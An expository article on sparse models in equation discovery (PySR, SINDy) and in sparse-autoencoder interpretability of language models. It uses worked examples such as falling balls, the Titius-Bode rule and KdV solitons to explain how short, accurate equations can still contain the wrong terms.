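# Sparse models that fit without explaining, in equation discovery and neural network interpretability

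## What do equation discovery and sparse dictionary learning each try to find?

Equation discovery infers both the form of a law and its constants from data, whereas an ordinary curve fit only adjusts the constants in a formula that a scientist supplies. Sparse dictionary learning describes each vector in a large collection as a sum of a few building blocks, drawn from a big shared stock that the method also learns from the data. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use it to break the internal activity of language models into parts that people can understand.

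Researchers in both fields look for a description that is accurate and sparse, meaning that it has few active parts, and hope that it is also the true one. Those in equation discovery have been doing this for longer, and have had time to learn how a sparse, accurate description can still be false. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces the automated discovery of differential equations back to LAGRANGE, a program from 1993.

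### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for accurate, short formulas built from operators and variables. The program stores each candidate as an expression tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. *Symbolic regression for precision LHC physics* (2024) gives the example 3.1y(x² + 1). The root of its tree is a multiplication; one branch multiplies 3.1 by y, and the other adds 1 to the product of x and x. The tree has nine nodes, and the number of nodes is the usual measure of a formula's complexity.

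There are far too many trees to try them all, so most programs evolve them. *SymTorch* (2026) describes the search loop in PySR, the open-source program that Cranmer (2023) presented in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*. PySR keeps several populations of formulas. It draws a small random group from one of them, usually a pair, and scores each formula on accuracy and complexity together. The fittest wins with a set probability. PySR copies the winner and alters the copy by changing, adding or removing a node, or by swapping a branch with another formula. It then accepts the result with a probability that depends on its fitness. During the search, it also simplifies the algebra and tunes the constants numerically.

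A longer formula can nearly always fit the data more closely, so error alone is not enough to choose between formulas. The search therefore returns a trade-off curve of error against length, called the Pareto front. *DeSyR* (2026) defines the front as the formulas that no other formula dominates, where one formula dominates another if it is no worse on either measure and strictly better on at least one. Someone still has to choose a formula from the front. PySR's default rule of thumb is to consider only formulas whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest, and choose the one where a small increase in length gives the largest drop in the logarithm of the error.

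Schmidt and Lipson (2009) gave the landmark demonstration of equation discovery in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*. They filmed oscillators on an air track and swinging pendulums, including a chaotic double pendulum, and searched for conserved quantities such as energy. Because meaningless expressions such as sin²x + cos²x also stay constant, they required each candidate to predict how fast one variable changes relative to another, a ratio they could compute from both the formula and the film. The program returned about ten formulas of different lengths, which they inspected by hand. For the double pendulum, one of the short formulas was an inexact expression for angular momentum. At a somewhat greater length, accuracy jumped and then barely improved, and the formula at that jump was the exact energy law. In all their experiments, the formula at this point was an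 exact theoretical law, which helps explain why people came to trust short formulas.

The goal is the same as in 2009, but the search methods have changed. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), a language model proposes candidate terms, which are kept or dropped according to a numerical measure of each term's contribution. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) found that searches guided by language models were markedly more accurate than PySR.

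### Sparse identification

Evolving formulas is slow; the double pendulum took Schmidt and Lipson around 30 hours on 32 processor cores. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, replaced the open-ended search with a choice from a list. Their method, sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics or SINDy, applies to systems that change over time, and it writes the rate of change as a weighted sum of a few functions from a fixed candidate library:

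Ẋ ≈ Θ(X) Ξ

Here X is a table of measurements with one row per moment and one column per variable, and Ẋ is the matching table of rates of change. Θ(X) has a column for every function in the library, evaluated at every moment. Ξ holds the unknown coefficients, with one column for each variable's equation. Ordinary least squares would give every function a nonzero coefficient. To get a sparse answer, Brunton and colleagues fit by least squares, set every coefficient smaller than a cutoff λ to zero, refit with the remaining functions, and repeat until no more coefficients fall below the cutoff. An alternative, the LASSO, adds to the squared error a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values (an L1 penalty), but it takes more computation on large data sets.

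The whole procedure can be done by hand for a falling ball. In *Discovery of Physics from Data*, de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019) simulated balls whose velocity v, positive upwards, obeys v̇ = −9.8 + Dv, where D is a negative drag coefficient. Suppose D is −0.5 and the library contains 1, v and v².

The method first estimates rates of change. Suppose two velocity readings, a tenth of a second before and after some moment, are −7.42 and −8.58 metres per second. Dividing their difference by 0.2 seconds gives an acceleration of −5.8 metres per second squared at a velocity of about −8. An error of only 0.02 in one reading would have changed that estimate by 0.1. Noise causes the method so much trouble because differentiation magnifies it. The following table lists five invented estimates of this kind, with errors of up to 0.2.

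| Estimated v̇ | 1 | v | v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −7.9 | 1 | −4 | 16 |
| −5.8 | 1 | −8 | 64 |
| −3.9 | 1 | −12 | 144 |
| −1.7 | 1 | −16 | 256 |

The last three columns are Θ. Least squares on all of them yields

v̇ = −9.63 − 0.44v + 0.0036v²

With a cutoff of 0.1, the v² term goes. Refitting on the two remaining columns yields

v̇ = −9.74 − 0.495v

and since both coefficients exceed the cutoff, the procedure stops. The terms are now the right ones and the numbers are close to −9.8 and −0.5.

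The three-term equation fits the five estimates better than the shorter equation, with a total squared error of 0.018 against 0.064, because the extra term fits measurement error. The deleted term had a sizable effect, contributing 0.9 to an acceleration of −1.7 at a velocity of −16. The cutoff is based on the size of a term's coefficient, which depends on the units and on how large the function gets. The refit then adjusts the other coefficients to compensate for the deleted term.

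Brunton and colleagues' main example was the Lorenz system, three coupled equations whose solutions are chaotic. Polynomials in three variables up to fifth order give 55 candidate terms for each equation, excluding the constant, so there are 165 possible coefficients. Only seven are nonzero in the true system. The method identified the right terms and estimated their coefficients to within 0.03% of the true values.

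### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer of a neural network produces for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word) of it. Interpreting this vector one number, or neuron, at a time is often difficult because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers therefore tend to define a feature as a direction in the space of activations, which may involve many neurons. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) use this definition in their review, *Unboxing the Black Box*.

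The superposition hypothesis is one explanation for why a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This can work only if the features are sparse, meaning few are present at once.

A plane can represent three features without loss if only one is active at a time, but their overlap causes errors when they are active together. Suppose the features have directions f₁, f₂ and f₃, each of length 1 and 120 degrees apart. An activation of 2f₁ projects onto the three directions as 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. But if f₁ and f₂ are both present with strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same method recovers each at half its true strength.

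A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this packing. It is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large learned set. For an activation x it computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)  and  x̂ = Dz + c

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and b and c are constant offsets. The first half is the encoder. Its output z is the sparse code, a list of strengths that are mostly zero. D is the dictionary; each of its columns is an atom, a direction in activation space. One atom together with the rule for when it is active makes a latent. Some designs save on parts: Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the same weights for encoder and dictionary, much as the example in the plane uses the same three directions to read and to write.

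Training adjusts all these weights to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a great many activations. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the strengths in the code, weighted by λ, and it pushes most of them to zero. Cunningham and colleagues also held every atom to length 1, since otherwise the network could dodge the penalty by growing the atoms and shrinking the code. Newer designs set the sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths for each activation and discards the rest; BatchTopK applies the same kind of limit across a batch of activations, so that some can use more latents than others; JumpReLU learns activation thresholds.

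Two numbers usually describe the result. One is L0, the count of active latents per activation. The other is explained variance, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, define as

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

Explained variance is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect. For a sense of scale, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the language model Gemma-2-2B and allowed between 80 and 320 of them to be active at a time.

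The results can look very convincing. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 atoms most closely. One latent responded to Arabic script, and no single neuron behaved similarly. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active.

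### The two forms side by side

Written as tables of numbers with one row per sample, both methods approximate a data table by a product of two others.

| | Sparse identification | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Ẋ ≈ Θ(X) Ξ | X ≈ Z Dᵀ |
| For one sample | ẋᵢ ≈ Ξᵀθ(xᵢ) | xᵢ ≈ D zᵢ |
| Target | Rates of change | The activations themselves |
| Building blocks | Known functions, listed in advance | Atoms, learned from the data |
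| Coefficients | One sparse set, shared by all samples | A separate sparse code for each sample |

(The table leaves out the SAE's constant offset.) In sparse identification, Θ(X) is computed from the measurements, so only the coefficients are unknown. The Lorenz system had 165 coefficients to fit and 100,000 sampled moments. The coefficients specify the law, which is the same at every moment. In an SAE, the dictionary and the codes are both unknown. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions contains about 2.1 million numbers, not counting the codes, and the form doesn't require any two activations to use the same atoms. The encoder partly constrains the codes, because it must produce all of them with one fixed rule.

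The two methods are most alike when the dictionary is held fixed. Finding the code for one activation is then a sparse regression, with the atoms as the candidate library, and both Brunton and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues draw on compressed sensing theory for it. But sparsity still serves a different purpose in each method. Sparse identification has many more samples than candidate terms, so least squares normally gives a single answer, and sparsity removes terms from it. Finding the code for an activation involves many more unknowns than equations. In the plane with three directions, f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 0, so the activation 2f₁ is also exactly 3f₁ + f₂ + f₃, and there are infinitely many other ways to write it. All of them reconstruct the activation perfectly, so sparsity is the only reason to prefer 2f₁.

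An SAE also predicts less than an equation does. An equation for v̇ predicts how v will change from a given state, so one can run it forward and compare the result with a new experiment. An SAE only approximates the activation it is given. Its training does not use what the network does with the activation afterwards, so Bricken and colleagues could treat a latent's effect on the network's output as independent evidence about that latent.

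### Three things "explains" can mean

Someone who reports that a sparse model explains the data may mean that it predicts held-out data, contains the right terms, or gives correct answers when conditions are changed.

Prediction on held-out data is the easiest of these to check. De Silva and colleagues used data from balls that were each dropped twice from a bridge. They fitted an equation to one drop and used it to predict the ball's height 2.8 seconds into the other. For an SAE, the equivalent measure is explained variance on activations not used in training. A good score does not show that a model has the right terms. On the bridge data, an equation with a v² term and one without it predicted about equally well.

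A model achieves structural recovery when it contains the right terms, and for many users this is the goal. Donovan and Su (2022), in their tutorial *Equation Discovery from Data*, describe the aim as understanding the underlying system, not just forecasting it. For an SAE, structural recovery would mean that the atoms correspond to the true features, the variables that the network represents, if there is a definite set of them.

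The falling ball shows how changed conditions differ from held-out data. All five readings came from a ball on its way down. For the same ball thrown upwards at 20 metres per second, the true law gives an acceleration of −19.8, the two-term equation gives −19.6, and the three-term equation, which fitted the readings more closely, gives −17.0. For an SAE, the conditions change when the inputs are of a new kind, or when a researcher alters a latent's strength to see whether the network's output shifts as expected from the latent's description.

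A model with the right terms can still predict poorly. With noisy data from the Lorenz system, Brunton and colleagues recovered the right terms and the overall shape of the motion, but they could not forecast individual trajectories for long because chaos magnifies even tiny errors in the coefficients. *LLM-SRBench* (2025), a benchmark for equation discovery with language models, therefore scores symbolic accuracy, error within the training range and error outside it separately.

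For equations, people expected sparsity to deliver all three for roughly these reasons. Extra terms fit noise, so removing them should improve prediction on new data. Most physical laws have few terms, so the shortest accurate equation should be the law, and Brunton and colleagues add that compressed sensing guarantees, with high probability, that efficient methods find the sparse solution. A true law also holds where nobody has taken measurements. Brunton and colleagues illustrate this with Kepler, whose ellipses described the planets' orbits but not what a planet would do if disturbed, and Newton, whose dynamics could be used to put a spacecraft on the moon.

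The middle step matters most, and it works only under certain conditions. The library must contain the true functions. The compressed-sensing guarantee applies to measurements that are random and "incoherent", which loosely means that the candidates do not resemble one another on the data. In the falling-ball table, the columns v and v² have a correlation of −0.96, and with candidates that similar, the data may not determine the equation.

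The case for SAEs relied on the same step. Bricken and colleagues pointed to a long-standing hypothesis that many of the variables underlying natural data are sparse, and to toy models in which networks store sparse features as overlapping directions. Cunningham and colleagues cited experiments and theory showing that reconstruction with an L1 penalty can recover the features that generated the data. If the atoms are the network's own variables, then a latent should keep its meaning on unfamiliar text, and changing its strength should change the output predictably. According to Korznikov and colleagues, a fundamental premise of the method is that optimising reconstruction and sparsity together will align the atoms with the true features. The training loss contains only those two quantities, so it does not measure whether the atoms match the true features, just as the least-squares fit does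 not measure whether its terms match the true law.

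## How can a short equation fit well and contain the wrong terms?

Short formulas were fitting data for no good reason long before computers began to search for them. In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Titius published a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, which Johann Bode later made famous. In units of the Earth's distance, it is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury is an exception and gets 0.4 alone.

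| | Rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Saturn was the outermost planet that Titius knew. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus, within about 2% of the next distance in the Titius-Bode sequence, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found the dwarf planet Ceres in the gap at 2.8 AU. But the rule's distance for Neptune, discovered in 1846, was 29% too large, and no accepted physical theory yields the rule. Its fit to six planets was weak evidence because it used two constants, a doubling and an exception. However, it also predicted the distances of Uranus and Ceres before they were discovered.

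An equation discovery program can produce a short, well-fitting equation with the wrong terms in at least four ways. Differentiation may amplify noise in the data until a wrong term fits better than a right one. Two candidate terms may take such similar values on the data that the program picks the wrong one. The program may delete a true term because its coefficient falls below a cutoff. The true term may also be missing from the library of candidate terms, so the program uses other terms to approximate its effect.

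### Balls dropped from a bridge

The falling-ball study by de Silva and colleagues is a good example because the physics is familiar. In June 2013, experimenters dropped eleven balls, twice each, from a bridge in Vancouver about 35 metres above the landing site, and filmed them with a hand-held iPad at 15 frames a second. One recording of the bowling ball was corrupted, so that ball was excluded, leaving a golf ball, a baseball, a tennis ball, a volleyball, two basketballs and four whiffle balls (light plastic balls with holes). A typical drop gave 49 height readings. The library contained the ten polynomial terms in height and velocity up to third degree.

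De Silva and colleagues first fitted a separate equation to each ball's data. Most of the equations contained a false height term, as if the force on a ball depended on its height. Two others contained only a constant, with no term for air resistance.

They then required all the balls to share the same terms, while letting the coefficients differ. For each candidate, the program added up the sizes of its ten coefficients, one per ball, and deleted the candidate everywhere if the total was below 1.5. Only a constant and a velocity term survived, which is what one would hope for from gravity and drag. The coefficients were less reassuring. Four of the ten balls show the range:

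| Ball | Acceleration, first drop | Acceleration, second drop |
|---|---|---|
| Whiffle ball 2 | −9.81 − 0.56v | −9.79 − 0.48v |
| Golf ball | −9.34 + 0.05v | −9.44 − 0.03v |
| Volleyball | −8.11 − 0.08v | −9.64 − 0.23v |
| Blue basketball | −6.71 + 0.15v | −7.50 + 0.07v |

Velocity is negative on the way down, so drag needs a negative coefficient. Seven of the twenty equations have a positive one, which would mean that air pushes a falling ball downwards, and harder the faster it falls. The constants range from −6.71 to −9.81, so from these data alone one might conclude that gravity differs from ball to ball. In the basketball's first equation, the constant is too small in magnitude and the drag term has the wrong sign. These errors partly cancel, and at 20 metres per second the equation gives an acceleration of −9.7, close to that of gravity alone.

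Even the velocity term is doubtful. For most of each fall, the balls moved fast enough for drag to grow roughly with the square of velocity, which the textbook equation represents with a v² term. De Silva and colleagues point out that the drag coefficient falls as speed rises, which may make the force look more linear. The shared equation is short and sensible, but its velocity term probably approximates more complicated physics.

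De Silva and colleagues also compared four models of increasing complexity: a constant; a constant and v; a constant, v and v²; and a deliberately overfitted equation with a low cutoff. At 2.8 seconds into the other drop, the overfitted equation predicted only slightly worse than the models with drag. The differences became obvious when they raised the starting height and extended the forecasts to 15 seconds, about five times as long as the recorded falls. The forecasts began to separate after six or seven seconds, and the golf ball's height in the overfitted model then fell towards minus infinity. The golf ball's other three models stayed fairly close together, although the one with v² predicted too fast a descent because that term had the wrong sign and cancelled the drag.

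### Noise in the rates of change

The camera recorded heights, but the equation is about acceleration, so the program had to differentiate twice. De Silva and colleagues estimated that the height readings were off by about 5 centimetres. Taking differences twice at 15 frames a second would turn independent errors of that size into an error of about 28 metres per second squared, nearly three times gravity. They therefore smoothed the heights first, which by their estimate reduced the error in acceleration to the order of 1%. But a golf ball's drag is also a small effect, and the fit has to detect it despite the remaining error.

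A longer recording does not always average the noise away. Klishin, Bakarji and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Dynamical System Identification*, tested this on the Lorenz system, the chaotic system that Brunton and colleagues had used. Ten candidate terms give 1,024 possible sets of terms for each equation, and they scored every one, so a poor search cannot explain the failures. The true equation for ẏ contains x, y and xz. When the noise reached about 4% of the data's own variation, the equally short set x, xz and yz, which has one wrong term, began to score better than the true set. Above about 6%, many sets scored better than the true one.

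More data did not prevent this. A longer recording narrowed the range of noise levels in which the result depended on chance, but above that range the program selected a wrong equation with growing confidence. Klishin and colleagues traced the breakdown mainly to the estimated derivatives, which stopped resembling the true ones at almost a tenth of the noise needed to spoil the library columns. They used the simplest way of estimating derivatives, and better methods tolerate far more noise, so 4% is not a general limit.

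The same group tested their method on the Hudson's Bay Company's records of hare and lynx furs, a classic data set that exists in several versions. On a popular teaching version, which covers only 1900 to 1920, the method recovered the standard predator–prey equations at a tolerable noise level. On two longer versions, it produced only equations that the group judged spurious. A student who saw only the popular version would overestimate the method.

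### Candidates that resemble one another

The columns v and v² in the falling-ball table were hard to tell apart, and a similar resemblance between v² and height may have produced the false height terms. When a ball falls from rest with little drag, v² is close to 2g(h − x), where g is the strength of gravity, h the starting height and x the current height. On such data, a drag force proportional to v² is almost indistinguishable from a force that varies linearly with height. De Silva and colleagues attribute the height terms to overfitting, which is compatible with this explanation.

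Feng, Mangan and Jayadharan (2026), in *Ill-Conditioning in Dictionary-Based Dynamic-Equation Learning*, found a consistent pattern in such mistakes: the false terms correlate strongly with the true terms that are missing. In one simulation, of a prey species x₁ and two predators x₂ and x₃, the true equation for the prey was

ẋ₁ = 0.2x₁ − 0.118x₁² − 0.1x₁x₂ − 0.2x₁x₃

and SINDy returned

ẋ₁ = 0.119x₁³ − 0.273x₁²x₃

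The second equation has half as many terms as the first and shares none of them. The condition number of the six terms, which bounds how much a fit can magnify relative errors in the data, was about 800,000. Across their simulated systems, Feng and colleagues found that combinations of just two or three candidate terms could be this troublesome, and that the number of such combinations grew with the degree of the polynomials.

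One response is to prune the library before fitting. *AutoSINDy* (2026), which identifies correlated candidates as the main cause of unstable coefficients, considers candidates from simplest to most complex and rejects any that the accepted ones predict too well. This stabilises the fit. But Feng and colleagues object that in biology each candidate usually represents a particular mechanism, so one can't just drop it, and nothing guarantees that the simpler of two correlated candidates is the true one.

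The choice of fitting method matters too. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, gave a three-variable example in which the lasso, the method that penalises the sum of the coefficients' sizes, picks a false variable however much data it has. Let x₁, x₂ and e be independent random variables with variance 1, and let

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + noise

The true coefficients of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2, 3 and 0. Because x₃ contains two-thirds of x₁ and two-thirds of x₂, giving it a small positive coefficient t allows the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to fall by ⅔t each without changing the total contribution of either variable. The sum of the coefficients' sizes then falls by t/3, since x₃ adds t and the other two together lose 4t/3. Including x₃ also brings in a piece of e, which adds t²/9 to the average squared error. When t is small, t² is much smaller than t, so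 some amount of x₃ always lowers the total of error and penalty, whatever the weight λ on the penalty.

The argument does not depend on sampling error, so more data cannot help. With unlimited data and λ = 0.2, measured against the average squared error, the lasso's coefficients are 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3. A smaller λ shrinks the false coefficient but does not remove it.

Suppose the first coefficient in the true law is −2 rather than 2, and everything else, including the correlations between the variables, stays the same. Compensating for x₃ then moves this coefficient to −2 − ⅔t, which increases its size by ⅔t, and shrinks the coefficient of x₂ by the same amount. These changes cancel, so the penalty rises by the full t, and the lasso leaves x₃ out when λ is suitable.

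Zhao and Yu proved a general condition for the lasso to find the right variables. Regressing a false variable on the true ones gives a coefficient for each true variable. The condition concerns the sum of these coefficients, after flipping the sign of any whose variable has a negative coefficient in the true equation. If the sum lies strictly between −1 and 1 for every false variable, the lasso finds the right variables given enough data and a suitable penalty; otherwise, it generally fails. The sum is 4/3 in the first version of the example and 0 in the second. In their simulations with random correlations, when a quarter of the variables were true, the condition held in 73% of cases with 8 variables but only 4% with 64.

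Equation discovery runs into this problem even with perfect measurements. Tod, Both and Kusters (2021), in *Sparsistent Model Discovery*, took an exact, noise-free solution of the Korteweg–de Vries equation for water waves,

uₜ = −6uuₓ − uₓₓₓ

where the subscripts mark derivatives in time and space. On these data the false term uₓ closely tracks the true term uuₓ, and the lasso selected it at every penalty. A version of Zhao and Yu's total that ignores signs came to 1.69. A modified lasso, which penalises a term less if a first fit gives it a large coefficient, brought the total almost to zero and recovered the equation. On a second, chaotic equation the same remedy worked without noise, but 1% noise was enough to push the total back up to 1.77.

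SINDy usually uses thresholding rather than the lasso, and Zhao and Yu note that thresholding selects the correct variables when there are few variables and enough data. That guarantee applies to variables known exactly, but in equation discovery the library columns and the rates of change both come from the same noisy readings. Klishin and colleagues show what can happen with such data.

### Small terms below the cutoff

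Because the cutoff applies to coefficients, it can delete a term that has a large effect. De Silva and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.04 when they fitted the balls one at a time. Consider a ball whose true law is v̇ = −9.8 + 0.01v². At 25 metres per second the drag term contributes 6.25, almost two-thirds of gravity, but the cutoff would delete it. Now rewrite the law in kilometres and seconds:

v̇ = −0.0098 + 10v²

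The same cutoff keeps the drag term and deletes the gravity term. Donovan and Su had planetary data with distances in astronomical units and speeds in kilometres per second, and had to choose units that made the expected coefficients similar in size. This is easy if one already knows the equation. Rescaling the library columns to a common size only partly helps.

Lowering the cutoff to recover a missing term can also let in false ones. De Silva and colleagues found that the shared-term method identified the right terms for simulated balls, even with half a metre of noise in the heights. They then added a v² term with a coefficient of about 0.1 to the simulation. The term visibly changed the motion, but none of the fitted equations contained it, even without noise. When they lowered the cutoff enough to admit the term, the equations also gained false higher-order terms.

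The procedure is also greedy, so it cannot restore an essential term that it removes early, as *A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes* (2021) points out. Correlated columns make an early mistake more likely. When the data barely distinguish an active term from an inactive one, noise can give the inactive term the larger coefficient, so that the cutoff removes the true term and keeps the false one, as *Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery* (2025) describes.

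### A true term that is not on the list

In the examples so far, the library has included the true terms. When it doesn't, the fit uses other terms in their place. De Silva and colleagues simulated a ball with a realistic drag law that no polynomial expresses well. At a cutoff of 0.1, SINDy returned v̇ = −6.345. Gravity in the simulation was the usual 9.8, but the fitted constant also included the average effect of the missing drag.

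Donovan and Su tried the orbit of a single planet. If r is the distance from the Sun and ρ the rate at which it changes, then in convenient units the true law is ρ̇ = 1/r³ − 1/r². From a library of polynomials, SINDy produced

ρ̇ = 1.95 − 1.35r − 3.02ρ² + 0.16r²

and the predicted orbit slowly drifted away from the true one. It's tempting to read such an equation as a Taylor series, the standard polynomial approximation to a function. Donovan and Su checked this with a predator–prey model that polynomials can only approximate. As they made the model less polynomial, the Taylor version stopped oscillating, while the fitted equation continued to follow the true cycles. The fitted coefficients were therefore tuned to imitate the data, and one cannot translate them back into the true law by treating them as Taylor coefficients.

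Once they added powers of 1/r to the library, SINDy recovered the one-planet law almost exactly. They knew to add them only because they already knew about the inverse-square law. A richer library also brings more look-alikes, as their next experiment showed, although they did not explain it this way. With two planets, the true law for the first planet's angle was θ̇ = 1/r². The library contained that term, and SINDy instead found

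θ̇ = −0.75 − 1.00ρ² + 2.00/r

This reproduced the angle well. Conservation of energy makes 1/r² equal to 2E − ρ² + 2/r along any orbit with energy E, in these units. The planet in the simulation had 2E = −0.75, so the equation with the wrong terms is exact for that orbit but fails for orbits with any other energy.

### Variables that nobody measured

A library can only contain functions of measured variables, and some variables in real machines can't be measured. *SINDy vs Hard Nonlinearities and Hidden Dynamics* (Raffa Ugolini, Breschi and colleagues, 2024) tests SINDy on three benchmarks with hidden variables or abrupt changes in behaviour.

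The easiest case was a machine that places components on circuit boards. Its mounting head stops abruptly at either end of its travel, and smooth polynomials describe these stops badly. An equation for position alone explained 76% of the variation in unseen data but missed the oscillations and the stops. Adding velocity, computed from the recorded positions, raised this to 94%, higher than two methods designed for systems that switch between modes.

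In the second benchmark, water flows from an upper tank to a lower one, and only the lower level is measured. Equations built from the pump voltage and the lower level explained at most 73%, while a plain linear model that used past readings explained 87%. Raffa Ugolini and colleagues then assumed the form of the upper tank's equation, guessed its constants, simulated the hidden level and gave that to SINDy. The resulting equations explained 93%, but the researchers had supplied a good part of the physics themselves.

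The third was a simulated oscillator with hysteresis: its response depends on its past, through an internal variable that no sensor records. The law for this variable contains absolute values, so no finite polynomial reproduces it. Here too the researchers reconstructed the hidden variable by assuming part of the law. SINDy found the right terms when they used the true mass, stiffness and damping, but included one false term when they used guessed values. The equation with the false term predicted better on two of the three tests, with typical errors of 0.18 and 0.17 millimetres, against 0.25 and 0.30 for the equation with the right terms.

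### When a wrong equation is good enough

Many users want forecasts or control, and results like these support the view that the terms need not be true for those purposes. In the two-tank benchmark, too, the physics of flowing water implies square roots, but a polynomial equation for the lower tank did as well as one with square roots, and slightly better on the validation data used to choose between them. A controller that measures a machine many times a second only needs predictions that hold until the next few measurements, so an error in the equation's form may do little harm in that time. Titius and Bode's rule was also useful, because it encouraged astronomers to organise a search between Mars and Jupiter.

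The reply is right as long as conditions stay much the same. The oscillator's third test used a slow, steady push and pull, which brings out the hysteresis, and the equation with the right terms had the smaller error, 0.89 against 1.13 millimetres. Controllers also change the inputs to a system, so they can easily create conditions that the original data did not cover. And if only forecasts matter, a short equation has to compete with models that are not meant to explain anything. On the two tanks, a small neural network accounted for 95% of the variation, more than any equation that SINDy found.

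## When can the data not tell which equation is true?

Donovan and Su's equation for a planet's angle has wrong terms, but it gives the same rates of change as the true equation everywhere on the orbit they simulated. Cleaner measurements or a better search would therefore not have exposed the wrong terms.

An equation is identifiable if the available data determine it uniquely within a stated class of models, such as all polynomials up to third degree. Data that identify an equation within one class may not identify it within a larger one.

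### Adding something that is always zero

Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, proved the basic result. Let g be the list of observed quantities, such as a variable and its derivatives in space, and let the true law be

rate of change = F(g)

Suppose the class also contains a function H that equals zero at every observed value of g, but not everywhere. Then F(g) + H(g) = F(g) on all the data, so the equation with F + H fits exactly as well as the true one. Conversely, if two different functions F and G both fit, their difference F − G is zero on all the data but not everywhere. The law is therefore identifiable exactly when the class contains no such H. This argument works for any class closed under addition and subtraction, such as the polynomials.

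In Donovan and Su's example, F is 1/r² and H is 2E − ρ² + 2/r − 1/r². H is zero along an orbit of energy E, and adding it to F gives the false equation.

The larger the class, the more functions could serve as H, and the more varied the data must be to exclude them all. For linear equations, Scholl and colleagues showed that the observed quantities must be linearly independent. For polynomial equations, no polynomial relation of any degree may hold between them. If F may be any continuous function, the data must come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values, because otherwise H could be zero on the data and nonzero in the gap.

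Sparse equations are not closed under addition, since the sum of two three-term equations can have six terms. Limiting the number of terms can therefore rule out some of the other equations that fit the data. Two equations with at most s terms each differ by at most 2s terms, so the limit guarantees a unique answer if no combination of 2s or fewer candidate terms, with nonzero coefficients, is zero at every data point. When such a combination exists, the shortest equation that fits may be false.

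### One wave, two equations

Take the Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation for water waves again, with all its terms on one side:

uₜ + 6uuₓ + uₓₓₓ = 0

Here u is the suitably scaled height of the surface. Among its solutions are solitons, single humps that travel without changing shape:

u = (c/2) sech²((√c/2)(x − ct))

Sech is 1/cosh, so this is a smooth hump. Its peak is c/2 and it moves to the right at speed c, so taller solitons travel faster.

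Because the hump moves rigidly, it also satisfies the one-way wave equation

uₜ = −cuₓ

under which any shape drifts along at speed c. To check that it satisfies the KdV equation as well, differentiate the formula twice in x, which after some algebra gives uₓₓ = cu − 3u². Differentiating once more gives uₓₓₓ = cuₓ − 6uuₓ. Hence 6uuₓ + uₓₓₓ = cuₓ, and since cuₓ = −uₜ, the KdV equation holds.

In Scholl and colleagues' terms, F is −6uuₓ − uₓₓₓ and H is 6uuₓ + uₓₓₓ − cuₓ. H is zero everywhere on this wave, so any multiple of it can be added to F, and infinitely many equations fit the wave perfectly. Adding H itself gives −cuₓ, the right-hand side of the one-way wave equation. That equation has the fewest terms, so a sparse method favors it. It describes this wave correctly but is wrong as a general law, because it predicts that every wave travels at speed c whatever its height.

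Rudy, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations*, extended sparse identification to equations with spatial derivatives. Given a single soliton, their program returned the one-way wave equation. A second soliton with a different speed c′ removes the ambiguity, because on that wave 6uuₓ + uₓₓₓ equals c′uₓ, so H is (c′ − c)uₓ, which is not zero. Given two solitons of different heights, the program found the KdV equation.

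*Discover governing differential equations from evolving systems* (2023) repeated the exercise with noise-free waves of speeds 5 and 1. Each wave on its own yielded a one-way wave equation with that wave's speed. Two laboratories, each with data from a different wave, would therefore publish different laws that both fit their data perfectly.

The way a method combines several waves matters too. *Discovering PDEs from Multiple Experiments* (2021) used one data set with a single soliton and another with two. Fitting each separately gave the one-way wave equation for the single soliton and the KdV equation for the pair. Requiring both data sets to share the same terms, the remedy that had helped with the falling balls, instead gave the pair a false uₓ term:

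uₜ = −0.083uₓ − 5.9uuₓ − 0.99uₓₓₓ

Test error was only about 1% higher than with separate fits. With exact derivatives, the shared-terms approach did recover the KdV equation.

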